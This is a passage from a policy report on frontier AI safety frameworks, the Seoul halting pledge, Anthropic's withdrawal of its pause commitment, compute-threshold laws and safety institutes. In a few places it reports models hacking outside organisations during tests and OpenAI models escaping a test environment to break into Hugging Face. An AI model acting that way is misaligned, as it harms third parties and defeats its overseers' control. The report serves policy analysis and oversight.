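- risk governance, meaning who decides, who can object and who checks.

A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored the first three headings, another initially scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

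The table gives the overall scores. It also shows which frameworks include conditions for halting deployment or development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

| Company | Overall score | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
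| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a good deal without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% but copying the best answers would give 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, copying the best answers would give only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

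Companies were especially weak in three areas. Nine scored zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would find unacceptable. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

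The second weakness matters most for the Seoul pledge, because nobody outside a company can tell when a model has crossed a vague threshold.

Outside checks were also weak. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

These percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul pledge a company kept. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious standard, and several of their criteria go well beyond what companies promised. The pledge uses phrases like "as appropriate", so a company could follow it faithfully and still score badly. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

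### What a framework can't show

A company may do more or less than its framework promises, but Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score lower than a careless one with a well-written framework. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that is far too high. These limits may partly explain G42's strong result, because a company with less capable models is less likely to have to act on its promises.

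xAI shows how far a framework and conduct can diverge. It had promised to share the results of its tests, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. Its draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final framework in August, the thresholds were gone. Outsiders could detect this only because xAI had published the earlier draft and other people could test the model.

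Some researchers have tried to score behaviour instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined what sixteen companies had disclosed about keeping an earlier set of promises, made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, but companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so a low score could mean poor protection or secrecy.

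Asking the companies directly helps a little. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute sent them a survey that included questions on whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of unreleased models, but outsiders could not check most of the companies' answers.

Incidents in 2026 show what these methods can miss. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a security test in May, and did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. Reading either company's framework would not have revealed these events. They involve the kind of behaviour that companies pledged in Seoul to assess, though they do not prove that either company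 broke its pledge.

### The promise to stop

The Seoul promise to stop covers both development and deployment, but only six of the twelve frameworks in the table had conditions for halting both. METR's count does not measure how strict those conditions are.

Stelling and colleagues looked for a clear policy of halting development until safeguards were good enough, and no framework scored above 50%. The four that reached it all had gaps:

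- OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest capability level, but did not mention withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had already released.
- Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could exclude one that merely matched a dangerous model already available.
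- xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to take competitors' safeguards into account, and Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025. If one company lowers its standards, the others can cite that as a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

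Stelling and colleagues were able to compare two versions of the frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Outside teams will test safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI, same versions | xAI will notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without a figure |
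| Google DeepMind, same versions | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul pledge calls for a public explanation. They accept that the companies may have kept the same practices internally, or learned that the earlier wording was unworkable, but outsiders can't tell whether either is true without an explanation.

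Newer assessments suggest the frameworks have grown longer but not much stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for binding rules, but its findings on vague thresholds and weak audits agree with SaferAI's.

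### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy was close to the Seoul promise. The company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this language.

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause already had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, traces how it changed between versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, published in October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. By the time frameworks were due at the Paris summit, Anthropic's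 promise depended partly on what its competitors did.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards and sets out stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

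1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, and it has not yet matched their safeguards.

The most likely situation is probably a third one, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but does not promise one.

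Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to TIME. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. Some of the strictest security measures might also be impossible without government help, and American politics had turned against regulation.

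Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The Seoul pledge gives every company that signed it the same incentive.

These are serious arguments, but the first could have been raised when Anthropic made the promise. Miotti and Wasil had warned of this kind of retreat before Bletchley. Anthropic also gave up the commitment before it was tested, since by its own account the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race on, "has not yet arisen".

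The old policy did change what Anthropic did. The company says the requirement for stronger safeguards led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated them in May 2025 without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold. That requirement seems to have worked, and the company considered the burden reasonable, but the pause that the framework also called for would have been a far greater burden.

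On a plain reading, Anthropic's new policy breaks the Seoul pledge, or at least would if the company went ahead with a model whose risks it considered intolerable. The pledge makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could reply that the pledge lets each company set its own thresholds, and that it has explained its changes publicly, as the pledge requires. No government or independent body is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

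Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not honour. They also welcomed the new risk reports, due every three to six months. These explain why Anthropic thinks it is justified in proceeding, and they cover some models it uses only internally. Their main worries were that Anthropic would still mostly judge itself, and that other companies would copy the retreat without publishing similar reports.

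Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. The dispute is partly about what Anthropic's staff had told people. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the change, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding, an impression that an exception in a footnote does little to correct.

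### The November statement and the delays in training

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." According to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, more than 1,000 people have signed it. The signatories accuse the company of racing towards superintelligence, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

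Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* links the accusation about commitments to the February change. It lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, among the signatories. The statement is better evidence of lost trust than of a specific breach. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so their signatures don't show that they agree Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause.

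Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, quotes him as saying that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The earlier statement may have added to the pressure on him, but he had already called in September for the industry to slow down.

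OpenAI had acted earlier. In late September, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to shape the rules, shortly before American elections and the companies' planned share sales.

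As far as is publicly known, these delays are the closest that signatories have come to doing what they promised in Seoul. They also weaken the argument that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an indefinite halt. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not punish it for the delay. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide when it has done enough.

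Amodei still opposes a general pause. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That is much like the promise companies made in Seoul, except that someone other than the company would judge whether a model was safe enough.

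## Whether summit proposals reached law and later agreements

AI companies still set most of their own risk thresholds, but several governments now impose legal duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. No summit adopted a compute threshold, so lawmakers can't have taken theirs from a summit text. Where the summits influenced these laws, they mostly shaped the duties placed on developers.

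| Rule | Threshold | Main duty above it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | These duties since August 2025 |
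| South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP, set by decree | Assess and reduce risks, and report the results to a ministry | Since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | From January 2027 |

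### How an American number outlived its order

President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Besides the main threshold, the order set a lower one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly addressed the objection that compute thresholds miss small specialised models. It also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days.

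The rule on clusters was a version of the compute monitoring that Mark Brakel failed to get into the Bletchley Declaration. The White House presented the order as complementing the British summit, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the summit as a focal point for governments to set out their positions. The summit may therefore have affected when Biden acted, but the order built on promises companies had made to his administration in July.

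President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already started using its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener included it in a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a rule covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

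A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. He evidently objected less to the threshold than to what the earlier bill would have done to companies above it. SB 53 omits the shutdown requirement and the ban on release. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that significantly change their framework must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

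SB 53 puts much of the Seoul pledge into law, including its main weakness. A company that promises in its framework to stop at a certain risk threshold can now break the law by continuing, but the law doesn't require it to make that promise, and the company still chooses the threshold. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause and published an explanation.

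According to the law's findings, major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The findings don't attribute this to a summit, but the Seoul commitments had helped spread the practice beyond the three companies that started it. This supports the argument that voluntary pledges can prepare the way for law. It also shows the argument's limits, because legislators adopted the part of the pledge that companies had mostly kept (publishing a document) and left out the promise to stop.

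New York's law followed a similar course. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though it will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days. Both laws may face federal challenges, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

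### The EU's threshold and a phrase from Bletchley

The EU developed its compute threshold around the time of the first summit. The European Parliament added rules on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in June 2023. By October, negotiators were discussing a stricter tier for the most capable models, and they agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December, a month after the Bletchley summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, only a handful of models exceeded that figure when negotiators proposed it.

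A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, or change the threshold itself. Compute therefore works as a first filter, as Apollo Research had recommended for Bletchley.

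The Act's preamble lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, and one of the first, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", is worded exactly as in the Bletchley Declaration. The passage on control that Bloomberg quoted from the October draft was worded differently, so the EU's drafters probably took the phrase from the finished declaration. The Commission had helped to negotiate that text and may itself have suggested the phrase. A preamble imposes no duties, but it guides how people interpret the law, and this one includes loss of control among the risks a developer must consider.

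The Seoul commitments have a closer counterpart in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks a developer to:

1. write a safety framework with tiers of risk defined in advance;
2. assess each model against those tiers, usually with help from independent evaluators;
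3. continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable;
4. send its framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

The first three steps resemble what companies promised in Seoul. In the fourth, the company gives its reasoning to a public authority, which the Seoul pledge did not require. The company still makes the first judgement, but the Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model, impose fines and, if necessary, require the company to withdraw the model from the market.

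Several people who had worked on the summits helped write the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the British officials behind Bletchley, as a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, led the group on companies' internal governance. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper that proposed regulating frontier AI. Peter Haas's theory predicts that experts gain influence by taking such positions. But all four had also been working on the subject independently of the summits, so their presence doesn't show which clauses came from the summits.

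Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The Act's duties still apply to both companies. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI by 16 months. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

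South Korea is the only summit host outside the EU to have put a compute threshold into law. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the Seoul summit, and the government later set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP by decree. Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years, so the summit did not start the process. The government also promised to delay fines for at least the first year. South Korea had left compute out of the summit's texts but used it in its own law, where it did not need 26 other countries to agree on the same threshold.

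### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Britain seemed likely to turn proposals from its summit into law. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on companies. In February 2024 even the Conservative government wrote that it expected all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for highly capable AI. Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the party won the election.

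The promise weakened within weeks. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which lists the laws a government plans to pass, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish" suitable legislation. An opinion article, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), says that people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and that the government later suggested it might hold a consultation. Neither had appeared by March 2026.

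Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said that AI companies were outspending the British state on innovation and that ministers should approach them with "a sense of humility". Fear of losing investment is a plausible but undocumented explanation, since no minister has given it as the reason for dropping the bill.

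Ministers have since given a different reason. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that if Britain forced companies to accept independent testing, it could lose access to frontier models, most of which come from the United States and China. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him as saying that regulating when there is "no one to regulate" is as bad as having the companies but no rules.

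The EU is a counterexample, because it regulates American developers and they still sell there. But Britain is a much smaller market, and its government wants access to models before their release, which a company can refuse without losing any customers. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against compulsory early testing than against a duty to publish a safety framework, which California already imposes.

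Several incidents in 2026 put more pressure on the government. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports.

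Campaigners had already found another bill to amend, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the protection of essential services. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have to install equipment for this and hold regular drills. Control AI, which Andrea Miotti founded, backed the amendment. The idea reached Parliament three years after Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed it in their Bletchley paper, through a sympathetic MP rather than a summit.

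The government rejected the kill switch in September, after a member of the House of Lords proposed a similar power. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports the government's main argument, that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is true of models hosted abroad, but the argument doesn't address an emergency in a British data centre, the case Miotti had emphasised.

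Control AI also drafted a bill, introduced by Sobel in September, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to overcome or displace human authorities and so seriously damage national security. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Those could presumably include compute, but the definition contains no FLOP figure. Few bills of this kind become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to progress without government support.

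Narayan announced the government's own plans on 12 October in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He said Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, and promised to consider how the cyber bill could offer more protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. Incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked.

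Ministers then proposed a clause that may go further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That reading is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning in December against making independent testing compulsory. The government may want a reserve power that it doesn't intend to use soon, or Smith may have read the clause too broadly.

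A parliamentary committee took stock in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed ten gaps. Among them were the lack of:

- defined risk thresholds, which ministers had planned to work on in Seoul;
- a legal right to examine models, although government testing before release was a main outcome of Bletchley;
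- controls on training and on the use of unreleased models inside companies;
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Three years after Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, it had not made the summit's main ideas legally binding. The committee also asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue as G20 chair in 2027.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had similar ambitions abroad, and on 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. Under it, people could tell when AI was going wrong and intervene, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check developers' work. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also promises to pass the cyber bill, but doesn't announce a bill on frontier AI. Like Rishi Sunak in 2023, Burnham put an international initiative ahead of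 domestic law. Reynolds was less open to a global pause than to the compact. When asked whether Britain could push for a pause, he said "I don't think that is possible", although LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation* adds that he would not rule it out for the future.

### The safety institutes

The longest-lasting results of Bletchley may be the government bodies that test AI models. Sunak turned his AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. The leaders at Seoul wanted such institutes to work together, and a network of them first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Both institutes and the network have since changed their names.

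| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

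("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, uses the network's new name and records that the members have tested models together. The work has continued without the word "safety" in the name, but the change does reflect different priorities. The British institute now concentrates on security threats such as cyberattacks, and the American one on standards and competitiveness.

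The British institute started with £100 million to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It now has more than 100 technical specialists. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong but found that it worked as fast as a start-up. Anthropic benefits from good relations with the institute, but Clark's surprise seems genuine. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

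Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. But that access also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked foreign bodies from testing certain models, and that British testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had resumed by October. The testing agreement that governments and companies reached at Bletchley made no provision for a government blocking tests.

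Members of the House of Lords have proposed giving the British institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Those powers would protect the institute if a company refused to share a model, but not if the United States banned the company from sharing it.

American testing is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and explicitly rules out any licensing requirement. Officials use a classified process to decide which models qualify, so outsiders may never learn whether compute is one of the criteria. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing, puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gives the institute's parent agency a consultative role. The institute has separate testing agreements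 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Agreements outside the series in 2026

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 UN member states, a far wider membership than that of any AI summit. It was a forum for discussion and imposed no limits on frontier development. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments had shown much the same preference in New Delhi. The UN has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

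A new UN scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. Its work resembles the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, and they declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The UN may have borrowed from Bletchley, but both projects also used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model.

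China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, and its purposes include safe and fair development. The World Internet Conference's account of those purposes mentions no limit on compute, and its own report deliberately leaves a compute threshold out of its definition of frontier AI. The report recommends setting capability thresholds before a model is released and keeping the option of shutting the model down. Its co-leads, Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, have both taken part in the summit series, so Chinese and Western experts still exchange these ideas even when their governments sign different texts.

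The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The promise to hire auditors goes further than the Seoul pledge, which let companies decide whether to involve outsiders, but its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. The commitments Reuters describes don't include the ban Brakel had wanted on releasing models that fail an audit.

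The United States and China have agreed on less. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that they would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to remain under human control. The channel could be useful in a crisis and includes the two governments that any compute limit would need, but neither has yet announced a restriction on training.

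France returned to AI safety with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The phrase "where appropriate" also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, and the commitment to testing recalls that summit too. France had largely left safety out of its own summit 21 months earlier, so a host's priorities can change back.

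Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres requested a global framework with independent oversight. He wants it within a year, close to November 2027, when Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign his compact. Both are still requests, and Trump had already dismissed international guardrails in September, posting that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Whether any government has adopted a compute cap

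No government has adopted a compute cap of the kind Miotti proposed for Bletchley. Existing laws set compute thresholds above which developers must disclose information, assess risks or report incidents, but developers may then continue training. The EU comes closest to a limit, because the Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. It would have to base that order on the risk the particular model posed, and training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP would not be enough.

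American export controls have limited compute directly since October 2022, a year before the first summit, by restricting China's access to advanced chips. But their purpose is to preserve an American lead, and they do not limit what developers in the United States may train.

A cap would be especially difficult to introduce without the United States. The UN's scientific panel found that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, while China has about 15%. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed an American law that would ban superintelligence and pause work towards it until the country has safety regulations. Congress has not passed it, and Trump rejected even licensing in his June order.
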